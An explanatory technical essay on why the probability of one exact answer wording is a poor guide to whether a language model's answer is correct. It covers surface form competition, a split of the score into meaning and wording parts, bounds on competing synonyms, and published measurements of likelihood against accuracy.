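# Why strict likelihood fails to separate paraphrases from substantive errors in language model outputs, and proposed remedies

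## What likelihood measures and what counts as a correct answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Chatbots use those probabilities to write their answers, one small piece of text at a time. Researchers and engineers also use them to judge whether an answer is right. A high probability for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" looks like evidence that the model has learned the fact, and a low probability for the model's own answer suggests a guess.

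Likelihood is the probability of one particular string of words. Two strings can state the same fact and have very different probabilities, and a falsehood in everyday words can score above a truth in unusual ones. Grading by probability therefore risks marking a correct paraphrase wrong and a fluent error right. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from small corrections of the score to dropping it and comparing meanings instead.

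### From token probabilities to a score

Models cut text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on all the tokens so far. The sequence likelihood of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer y with T tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

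The product of many token probabilities soon becomes tiny, so programs usually add their logarithms instead. The sum, called the log-likelihood, is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable string. Taking logarithms doesn't change how answers rank, but dividing by the number of tokens can. The result of that division is the length-normalised log-likelihood, an average per token, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes perplexity as the standard metric during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Low perplexity means that the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next.

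Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Its sequence likelihood is 0.09, its log-likelihood (with natural logarithms) about −2.41, its average log-likelihood per token −0.80, and its perplexity 2.23. A longer answer to the same prompt, with six tokens of probability 0.5 each, has a sequence likelihood of about 0.016 and a perplexity of 2. The longer answer therefore has the better (lower) perplexity, even though the shorter one is nearly six times as likely.

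Papers disagree about which order to trust. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) points out that the product shrinks exponentially as an answer grows, and treats perplexity as a way to reduce that bias. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reported that length normalisation had become standard for choosing among listed options because it performed better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) calls it a heuristic and argues that it does harm. These last two judgements may both be right, because the 2024 paper scored text that the model itself had written, not listed options.

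Neither version gives any credit to other wordings of the same answer. The term "strict likelihood" refers to this sequence likelihood of one exact wording. In practice the measure is even stricter, because the same characters can be split into tokens in several ways. A string's full probability is the sum over all of these splits, but common practice counts only the standard one, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains. This seems to leave out little, since *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found most of a string's probability on the standard split. An answer's standard wording, however, need not hold most of the answer's probability.

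### Listed answers, the model's own answers, and reference answers

People have used likelihood as a proxy for correctness for three different purposes, and for much the same reasons each time. The model already computes it, the same input always gives the same value, and nobody has to run or trust a second model as a grader.

The oldest of these uses of likelihood is scoring multiple-choice tests. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to append each option to the question, run the model on the combined text, and add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice, so the model never has to write an answer. Some benchmarks divide each total by the number of characters in the option to avoid favoring short options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues,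 2026) attributes the method's popularity to its needing only one run per option, being deterministic, and allowing comparison across model sizes. Free-form answers take longer to produce and then have to be marked, now usually by an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. The judge adds cost and, according to Janeiro and colleagues, often gives a different verdict on a second run.

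In a variant of this method, *Signal and Noise* (2025) scores only the correct answer, using its negative log-likelihood divided by its length in bytes. It finds this a less noisy guide to a model's progress than accuracy, particularly for small models on tasks where their accuracy is no better than chance. In both variants, whoever wrote the test chooses the wording of the answers. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability.

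Likelihood can also measure a model's confidence in its own answer, without a reference answer. Welch and colleagues describe the typical use, selective generation, in which a system gives its answer only if the score reaches some threshold and otherwise abstains. Aichberger and colleagues propose a simple version that takes the most probable token at each step and uses the negative log-likelihood of the result as the measure of uncertainty. This takes less computation than competing methods, which sample several answers to each question, and some of which also use another model to compare the answers' meanings. But the likelihood measures only how strongly the model favors its answer. As Aichberger and colleagues note, a model trained on consistent but inaccurate text can be wrong with little sign of uncertainty.

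Likelihood can also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a checking program awards 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded reasoning more probable. This suits mathematics and code, but few answers in law or medicine are simple enough for a program to check. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that doesn't need a checking program. The model writes only the reasoning, the reference answer is inserted after it, and the likelihood of that answer becomes the reward.

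The justification is algebraic. Let z be the reasoning and y* the reference. If y* is the only string that gets a reward of 1, the model's expected reward equals its likelihood of writing y*, P(y* | x, z). Using the likelihood is also less noisy than scoring a sampled answer, because no answer is drawn at random. The equality fails when other strings are also correct. If the reference is "8/5", then "1.6" is correct too, but P(y* | x, z) doesn't count the probability the model puts on "1.6". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single correct string, and they defend the assumption empirically, because in their experiments a single reference gave a strong enough signal to train on.

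*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys a family of similar rewards based on this idea. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use the logarithm of the same probability, which still distinguishes between long answers whose plain probability is nearly zero. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, moved away from the product of token probabilities partly because they found it too sensitive to synonyms.

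This reward uses the same formula as a confidence score, but it scores the reference answer instead of the model's own. Welch and colleagues studied models that take images as well as text, and in one of their examples the model answers "3 inches" when the correct answer is 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer climbs steeply as its reasoning approaches that answer. By the time the model answers, its reasoning has more or less stated the answer already, so the likelihood of the model's own answer mostly measures agreement with the reasoning. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement by scoring the reference answer, which stays fixed while the reasoning varies. The likelihood then shows how strongly each piece of reasoning supports the right answer.

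### When a different wording is the same answer

Whether two wordings give the same answer depends on the question. "The bridge opened in May" and "The bridge opened on 3 May" are equally good answers for someone who wants to know the month, but only the second answers someone who needs the date.

*The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* develops a theory from formal semantics in which a question divides the possible states of the world into groups, one for each complete answer. The question about the month creates twelve groups, and both sentences identify the same one. The question about the date creates 365 in an ordinary year, and "in May" leaves thirty-one of them possible. Equivalence also depends on what the two parties already know. If both know that two names belong to one person, answers that differ only in which name they use are equivalent.

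A paraphrase gives the same answer to a question in different words, while a substantive error changes the answer, even if only a few words differ. All the wordings that give the same answer to a question form a meaning class.

Real answers do not always fall into such classes, because entailment can run in only one direction. "On 3 May" entails "in May", meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too, but "in May" does not entail "on 3 May". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) builds this asymmetry into its definition of equivalence. An answer can replace the reference if, given the question and its context, it has at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. "On 3 May" can therefore replace the reference "in May" when the question asks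 for the month, but "in May" cannot replace "on 3 May" when the question asks for the date.

Their examples, from a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages called SQuAD, show that the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether two answers are equivalent. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question is about types of teachers, but "June" cannot replace "every June". "P is not equal to NP" shares nearly all its words with the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP" but is a different claim. People seem to handle these cases without much trouble. Raters judged 55% of the answers that did not match the reference word for word to be equivalent, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same case agreed 92% of the time.

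### What it would take to separate a paraphrase from an error

One example will serve from here on. The question is what happened to unemployment in May.

- Reference: "Unemployment fell in May"
- Paraphrase: "Joblessness declined in May"
- Error: "Unemployment rose in May"

The paraphrase changes two of the reference's four words and keeps the answer. The error changes one word and reverses it. (Even here the question matters. A statistician who used "joblessness" for everyone without work, including people who had stopped looking, could fairly object to the paraphrase.)

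A score can separate the last two sentences in two senses. The weaker is ranking, where the paraphrase scores higher than the error. This is enough for a multiple-choice test, where only the order of the options matters. A system that must accept or reject a single answer needs the stronger sense, a threshold with the paraphrase above it and the error below. If the threshold is too high, the system rejects "Joblessness declined in May" (a false rejection), and if it is too low, the system accepts "Unemployment rose in May" (a false acceptance). The same threshold must also work for every other question, which is much harder. Suppose that on one question the right answer has a log-likelihood of −2 and the wrong one −3, while on another the right answer has −10 and the wrong one −11. The ranking is correct on both questions, but any threshold low enough to accept the second right answer also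 accepts the first wrong one.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of ranking quality. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect value is 1, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four answers above give 0.75. ROC-AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the score always equals the model's overall accuracy, so it has no calibration error but cannot rank answers.

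ROC-AUC usually pools answers to many questions, which can make it misleading. For example, suppose an easy question has nine right answers scored −3 and one wrong answer scored −2, while a hard question has one right answer scored −10 and nine wrong answers scored −9. Within each question, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The pooled ROC-AUC is still 0.81, because answers to the easy question score higher and most of them are right. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) therefore measures the link between probability and correctness across the questions of a dataset separately from the link among repeated responses to one prompt. The second link is the relevant one for telling "Joblessness declined in May" from "Unemployment rose in May", since both answer the same question.

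## How probability divides among wordings

A model can give "Joblessness declined in May" a low probability either because it assigns little probability to unemployment having fallen, or because it assigns plenty to that but divides most of it among more common wordings. The score alone doesn't show which. Algebra can separate the two causes and show how much wording must affect the score before an error scores higher than a correct paraphrase.

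### Meaning probability and wording probability

Take every complete answer that a model could write to a question q, and sort these strings into meaning classes so that each string s belongs to exactly one class m. The probability of a meaning is the total for its class:

P(m | q) = Σ P(s | q), summed over all strings s in m

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a "collapsing function" to assign each string to a class, so the probabilities of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count towards one total. In their experiments, the function is a second language model that extracts a short answer from each text.

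The probability of a wording, given its meaning, is its share of that total: P(s | m, q) = P(s | q) / P(m | q). Multiplying both sides by P(m | q) and taking logarithms splits the score into a part for the meaning and a part for the wording:

log P(s | q) = log P(m | q) + log P(s | m, q)

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any model and any way of sorting strings into classes. It doesn't require the model to determine a meaning before generating the words.

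Whether an answer is correct depends on its meaning. Two paraphrases have the same meaning probability, so any gap between their scores comes from the wording. The gap between a correct answer and an error can come from both the meaning probability and the wording, and the scores give only the sum of the two contributions.

Some invented numbers show what can happen. Suppose a model gives "unemployment fell" a probability of 0.7 and "unemployment rose" 0.3, and suppose the three sentences have these wording probabilities:

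| Answer | Meaning probability | Wording probability | String probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment fell in May" (reference) | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −1.97 |
| "Joblessness declined in May" (paraphrase) | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | −6.57 |
| "Unemployment rose in May" (error) | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −2.81 |

The error is about 43 times as likely as the paraphrase, although the model gives the paraphrase's meaning more than twice the probability of the error's meaning. Of the correct meaning's total probability of 0.7, about 0.56 falls on wordings outside the table, such as "It fell" or "It went down", and the table's two correct sentences share the rest.

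In general, an error e with meaning m′ outscores a correct wording p with meaning m exactly when

P(e | m′, q) / P(p | m, q) > P(m | q) / P(m′ | q)

That is, the error scores higher than the paraphrase if its advantage in wording is larger than its disadvantage in meaning. Here the advantage is 100 to 1 and the disadvantage is 7 to 3. Greater confidence in the right answer helps little. If the model gave "fell" a probability of 0.98, the error would still score twice as high as the paraphrase, and the order would change only above 0.99.

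Real gaps can be far larger than the one in the invented example. On a question about identifying minerals, Janeiro and colleagues measured a log-likelihood of −28.9 for the correct option "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" and −11.6 for the wrong option "Weigh the mineral". "Streak test", the usual name for dragging a mineral across a tile, scored −10.6. If the two correct wordings count as one answer, the difference of 18.3 between them comes entirely from wording, and it makes "Streak test" nearly 90 million times as likely.

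A single low score is therefore ambiguous. The paraphrase's 0.0014 is 0.7 × 0.002, but a model would give the same score if it assigned a fall in unemployment a probability of only 0.007 and this wording of it a probability of 0.2. High scores are more informative. A wording probability can't exceed 1, so a meaning is always at least as probable as any one of its wordings. If a single string has a probability of 0.6, its meaning has at least 0.6 and no other meaning can have more than 0.4. Strict likelihood is so safer with short answers that have one usual form than with whole sentences, where even the most natural wording may get a small share.

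### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues named this division of probability among wordings "surface form competition". A model's probabilities over all possible answers add up to 1, so probability given to one wording is unavailable to the others. Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". People pick "Whirlpool bath" because it is the only option that makes sense. A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are good answers that the test doesn't offer. This can leave "Whirlpool bath" with a lower probability than "Puddle".

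GPT-3 favored "Canada" for the same reason when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA". Both names refer to the same country, so the change lowers the wording probability without changing the meaning probability.

A more probable meaning can score lower than a less probable one even when its wording isn't rare, because its probability is divided among several wordings. Suppose one meaning has a probability of 0.6 and six equally common wordings, while another has a probability of 0.4 and only one wording. Each wording of the first meaning gets 0.1, and the single wording of the second gets 0.4. Strict likelihood therefore picks the less probable meaning, whichever of the six wordings the test lists. For this reason, Holtzman and colleagues warn that the method favors answers with few paraphrases.

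How probability divides among wordings matters little when a model writes its own answer. If most of the probability is on correct strings, the model will probably produce one of them. The division becomes a problem when someone picks one string in advance and treats its probability as the probability of the answer.

To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition among wordings. They used COPA, a dataset in which the task is to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first ending the higher probability, although bars usually close because it is late. The researchers then reversed the item and scored the words "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string was now the same for both options, and GPT-3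 gave it the higher probability after "It was 3 AM so". In the original item, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM", an equally good answer, lowered the log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20, but in the reversed item it stayed at about −12.

The results for the whole dataset are less clear. Reversing the items raised the accuracy of plain likelihood at four of the eight model sizes, lowered it at three and left it unchanged at one. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues still think competition is the main reason plain likelihood does worse than their corrected score, which divides out how common an answer is. They suggest that the original items read more naturally than the reversed ones, which could hide some of the benefit of reversing them. That is plausible, but the totals give little sign that competition lowers accuracy much on COPA. The bar example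 is better evidence that competition can determine a model's answer to a particular question.

### When competition can change a prediction

How much probability do the unlisted wordings take? Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned this into a quantity that can be bounded. Let L be the set of listed options and x the prompt, and for each option ℓ let G_ℓ be its meaning class, including ℓ itself. The amount of surface form competition is

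SFC = Σ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over the options ℓ in L

Each bracket is the probability assigned to an option's unlisted synonyms. Ideally, the prediction would be the option with the largest class total, P(G_ℓ | x), rather than the one with the most probable string. Suppose a test based on the invented example offered only "Joblessness declined in May" and "Unemployment rose in May". The class totals would be 0.7 and 0.3, so the ideal rule would select the first option, which is the paraphrase, whereas strict likelihood selects the second, which is the error.

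The ideal rule needs a complete list of synonyms for every option, which hardly anyone ever has. (A later remedy estimates the totals from sampled answers.) The probabilities of the listed strings themselves are easy to compute, however. Wiegreffe and colleagues call their sum the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA. If the meaning classes don't overlap, their totals can't add up to more than 1, and subtracting the listed strings from both sides gives

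0 ≤ SFC ≤ 1 − PMA

Unlisted synonyms can have at most the probability that the listed options leave over. They often have much less, because the remainder also includes strings that match no option in meaning, such as "I don't know".

The bound is guaranteed only if no option is the beginning of another. A score computed from an option's tokens alone is the probability that the answer begins with those tokens, so the probability of "2" may include the probability of "200". The sum can then count the same probability twice and exceed 1. This is uncommon. Wiegreffe and colleagues found at most 24 such questions among 1,140 from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 5 among 500 from CommonsenseQA.

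The bound makes it possible to certify some predictions as safe. Let ŷ be the option with the highest probability and y₂ the runner-up. Competition cannot have changed the prediction if

1 − PMA < P(ŷ | x) − P(y₂ | x)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The PMA is the sum of the two, 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for all other strings combined. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45, still less than the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath".

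A prediction that fails this test may still be right. With the reference and the error as the two options, the invented numbers give a PMA of 0.20, a remainder of 0.80 and a gap of 0.08. Strict likelihood picks the right answer even though the prediction fails the test badly. If the paraphrase replaces the reference, the remainder is 0.94 and the gap is 0.06, so the prediction fails again, and this time it is wrong. When a prediction fails the test, a grader cannot tell from the remainder and the gap whether it is right.

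The share of predictions that pass the test depends heavily on the prompt. In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, it ranged from none to all, and was highest when the prompt listed lettered options and the model had only to supply a letter, which has no synonyms to compete with it. Passing guarantees that strict likelihood chooses the same answer as the ideal rule, but that answer can still be wrong.

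### Testing the premises

The argument against strict likelihood depends on the first three premises below. Attempts to repair strict likelihood by recovering the probability of the meaning also depend on the fourth.

1. Each answer string has one meaning.
2. Whether an answer is correct depends on its meaning and not on its words.
3. Differences in wording probability are often large enough to outweigh differences in meaning probability.
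4. The meaning to which a model gives the most probability is usually the right one.

Sentences are often ambiguous, so the claim that each string has one meaning is not literally true. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from a more general formula, in which a string's probability is a sum over all the messages it might express. For example, "Unemployment fell in May" could refer to the number of people out of work or to the unemployment rate, and the number can fall while the rate rises if the workforce shrinks faster. The score of an ambiguous string combines the probability of each meaning with the probability of expressing that meaning in those words, which makes strict likelihood even harder to interpret. Ambiguity is a bigger problem for the remedies, because if a string can belong to two classes, their totals may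 add up to more than 1, and the bound on competition no longer holds.

The claim that correctness depends on meaning is less disputable, but it fails for questions that ask for particular words, such as spelling tests or requests for an answer in French.

There is good evidence that wording can often outweigh meaning in determining a sentence's probability. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt BLiMP, a well-known grammar test made of pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, in versions with common, rare and very rare words. From the most common words to the rarest, the log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 on average. With natural logarithms, this is a factor of 13 for each word, or about 400,000 over a five-word sentence. Not all of the drop is due to wording. For example, the test sentence "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself"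 also describes an odder situation than most sentences do. Replacing a word with a rare synonym would presumably lower the probability less.

Word frequency also affects which of two sentences a model favors. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared sentences about possible events with sentences about impossible ones. Models favored the possible event less reliably when the critical word in the impossible sentence was common, and more reliably when the one in the possible sentence was. This resembles the reversal in the unemployment example, with impossible events in place of wrong answers.

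A test designer can remove much of wording's influence, however, by comparing strings with the same wording probability. That probability then cancels, and the ratio of the strings' scores equals the ratio of their meaning probabilities. In the invented numbers, "Unemployment fell in May" and "Unemployment rose in May" score 0.14 and 0.06, the same ratio as their meaning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so strict likelihood works well for that pair.

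In the grammar test, rare words made the sentences far less probable, but White and Arase found that accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The rare words generally appeared in both sentences of a pair, so they lowered both scores with little effect on whether the model could tell the sentences apart.

Hu and colleagues reached a similar result with the opposite aim. They wanted to measure grammar, so the probability of the message was the nuisance. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. When they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from many different pairs, no score they tried separated the two with a ROC-AUC above 0.75. Within matched pairs, the grammatical sentence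 had the higher probability about 80% of the time, so matching evidently helps but doesn't make the comparison reliable.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over from grammar to facts. With rare words, White and Arase found the largest losses in pairs that depend on knowing something about a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. Pairs that depend on agreement endings, as in "these books", showed little loss. Factual answers are probably more like the first group, since "fell" and "rose" differ in the meaning of one word. Matching also requires someone to write the incorrect version of each sentence, whereas a person grading a chatbot's free answer usually has only that answer, in the model's own wording. This may partly explain why Zenn and Geiping found probability to be a poor guide among repeated answers to one prompt, although those answers can differ in reasoning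 as well as wording.

Even a perfect correction for wording can fail because it relies on the remaining premise, that the most probable meaning is usually right. The best evidence for this premise comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who studied base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. When such a model gave its most probable meaning a probability of 70%, that meaning was correct in roughly 70% of cases. This agreement broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, and also when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Even where it held, about three in ten answers at that level were wrong, and the score couldn't identify which ones. If unemployment actually rose in May, an exact meaning score would still favor "fell", while strict likelihood would, by luck, correctly rank "Unemployment rose in May" above "Joblessness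 declined in May".

False beliefs of this kind ("belief" here means only the probability a model assigns to a meaning) have several sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Real training text also contains popular mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that models confidently repeat many of the common misconceptions that the TruthfulQA question set asks about.

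The training that turns a base model into an assistant can make the problem worse. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), this training pushed thousands of wrong answers to a confidence of 0.95 or more. The researchers then sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept giving the same invented name. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, the model was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its sampled answers agreed. Wording has little to do with these errors. The model keeps returning to the same wrong answer, so adding up the probability of all that answer's wordings would only raise its score.

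## How well likelihood tracks correctness in measurements

Zenn and Geiping made the broadest measurements of the link between likelihood and correctness. They tested fourteen models of up to about 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Half were base models and half were post-trained, meaning trained further as assistants. Each model answered up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), three subjects from MMLU, MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (writing Python functions) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

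Zenn and Geiping also varied the decoding method, the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Four of their eight methods work one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling favors likely tokens, and top-k, top-p and ε-sampling discard unlikely ones. The other four look for answers that are probable as a whole. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, while best-of-N samples N complete answers and keeps the most probable one. Scalable power sampling and power-SMC approximate a distribution in which every answer's probability is raised to a power above 1 and rescaled, which makes probable answers even more probable.

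This design allowed them to ask at four levels whether higher likelihood goes with more correct answers:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Do likelier answers tend to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Model, dataset, decoding method and its settings | Usually |
| The response | Model, question, decoding method and its settings | No consistent link, except on MATH500 |
| The method's settings | Model, dataset, decoding method | No consistent link |
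| The decoding method | Model, dataset | Not reliably |

### From one question to the next

For the first row, Zenn and Geiping sorted a model's answers by log-likelihood, split them into ten equal bins, and correlated each bin's average log-likelihood with its accuracy. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but still positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. The decoding method made little difference, except for beam search, which normalises for length in their software.

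Binning makes the link between likelihood and correctness look stronger than it is for individual answers. Suppose accuracy rises in equal steps from 45% in the least likely bin to 55% in the most likely, with the bins evenly spaced in log-likelihood. The binned correlation is 1, but the ROC-AUC is only about 0.54, barely better than guessing. When Zenn and Geiping used a rank correlation over individual answers instead, the pattern across datasets was the same but the values were less extreme.

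IFEval was the exception. Base models had negative correlations there, often large ones, so their more probable answers were more likely to break the instructions. Post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few examples of people following instructions, or may not distinguish likely text that obeys an instruction from likely text that ignores it. Both explanations are guesses, but the behavior makes sense for a model trained only to continue text, since the text after a request on a web page often doesn't comply with it.

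Likelihood also tracked correctness better where the model was more accurate. Across datasets and methods, accuracy correlated with the strength of the link between likelihood and correctness at r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Likelihood therefore tends to work least well as a grader on the tasks with the most errors to catch. Zenn and Geiping similarly caution that training a model on its own most probable answers may reinforce mistakes if the model starts out too inaccurate.

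They were somewhat surprised that base models did worse, because base models have a reputation for good calibration. But the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models was for the total probability of a meaning, not the probability of one long string, and a ranking test doesn't measure calibration.

### Several answers to one question

To compare answers to the same question, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt by low-temperature sampling and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness for each prompt. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. Likelier responses therefore tended to be right on some questions and wrong on others, with no way to know in advance which would be the case. Prompts with more correct responses tended to have higher correlations, but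 the spread was wide.

A standard identity shows why this is compatible with the positive results across questions. Let S be the log-likelihood of a response, C its correctness (1 or 0) and Q the question. Then

Cov(S, C) = Cov(E[S | Q], E[C | Q]) + E[Cov(S, C | Q)]

The first term on the right is positive if questions with higher average likelihood also have higher accuracy. The second is the average association between likelihood and correctness among responses to a single question. The total can be large even when the second term is zero.

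In the earlier ROC-AUC example with one easy and one hard question, the first term was positive and the second negative. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the second term is zero. A confidence measure assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, matching the model's accuracy on each kind. The measure is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

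In Zenn and Geiping's data, likelihood seems to indicate how hard the question is for the model, much like this measure. Answer length alone doesn't seem to explain this, since dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens hardly changed the rank correlations within datasets. Likelihood can still help a system decide when to abstain, but it is little help in choosing between "Joblessness declined in May" and "Unemployment rose in May".

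In self-consistency, a system samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. Zenn and Geiping found that, with low-temperature sampling, weighting each vote by the response's probability often did worse than a plain majority vote. The weighting should help if likelier responses to a question are usually right.

Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each response's vote by its log-probability divided by its length, and tuned how strongly this affected the vote. Across nine models and four datasets, the relative gains in accuracy were 1.1% with five responses per question and 0.8% with ten. Length-normalised probability only weakly distinguished right from wrong responses to the same question. When they paired one of each, the right one had the higher probability 59.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

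How the weights are set probably matters. With raw sequence likelihoods, a difference of 10 in log-likelihood gives one response about 22,000 times the weight of another, so a single sample can decide the vote. Dividing by length and tuning the weights prevents this. Still, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that none of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset significantly beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. A test with 1,171 problems could easily miss a gain as small as the one Taubenfeld and colleagues measured.

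The same paper also reports results for Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. In a formula combining six confidence signals, the log-probability of the answer tokens had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer therefore lowered the combined score, other signals being equal. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer before it writes the answer tokens, which fits the "3 inches" example from Welch and colleagues. The result is a reason not to assume that higher log-probability is always better, though the weight shows only what log-probability adds to the other five signals, and the sign did not flip in the 32-billion-parameter version.

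Trying to generate likelier answers did not reliably improve accuracy either. When Zenn and Geiping changed a decoding method's settings to produce more probable text, accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the datasets, even with its best setting chosen in hindsight. The two power-sampling methods reliably found more probable answers, but these weren't always more accurate.

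The study does not show how much of the weak link within questions is due to wording. Its prompts for mathematics and multiple-choice questions call for step-by-step reasoning, and the likelihood covers the whole response, up to 3,072 tokens, of which the final answer may be a single letter. Two responses to the same question can differ in method, intermediate steps, length, layout and choice of words. The link could be weak because wording swamps meaning, or because sound and flawed arguments are about equally predictable. Separating these explanations requires experiments that hold the knowledge fixed and change only the phrasing.

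The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the main experiments ran with Qwen3's thinking mode off. With it on, many responses reached the token limit before giving an answer.

### Sentences with the same meaning

A study of translation comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Researchers often compare how well models handle different languages by computing perplexity on translations of the same sentences, assuming that equal meaning makes the comparison fair. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested that assumption on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four human-written German versions. Two were independent translations, and the other two were rewrites of these with wording as different as possible.

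One study trained small English, German and multilingual models on proceedings of the European Parliament, then scored five versions of each sentence, one in English and the rest in German. The score was the average negative log-probability per token, where lower means more probable. A sentence counted as inconsistent if its English score fell between its German scores, because English would then look easier or harder than German depending on which German version the test included. With separate English and German models, 47% of the sentences were inconsistent, and with the multilingual model, 51% were. Two other measures, one per character and one based only on the rank of the correct token, gave between 50% and 52%.

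Averaging over the whole dataset helped. The four original German sets averaged between 6.43 and 6.64, all below the English 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the German versions of each sentence by score and built new sets from the sorted versions. The easiest set averaged 5.89 and the hardest 7.23, so German could score below or above English depending on the set. This shows how far wording can move a score, but not that ordinary comparisons of languages are usually reversed, since such extreme sets would not arise by accident. The gap of 1.34 between the easiest and hardest sets corresponds to a factor of about 3.8 in probability per token.

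*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are rarely identical in meaning, so there is no theoretical reason to expect them to have equal probabilities. For example, "Can you play chess?" is close in meaning to "Do you know how to play chess?" but depends more on context, because it could also be an invitation to a game. The objection is fair for the German rewrites, since some of the spread between them may reflect small differences in content. Likelihood is still unsuitable as a grader, because a grader should accept any wording that answers the question correctly, whether or not its meaning is identical.

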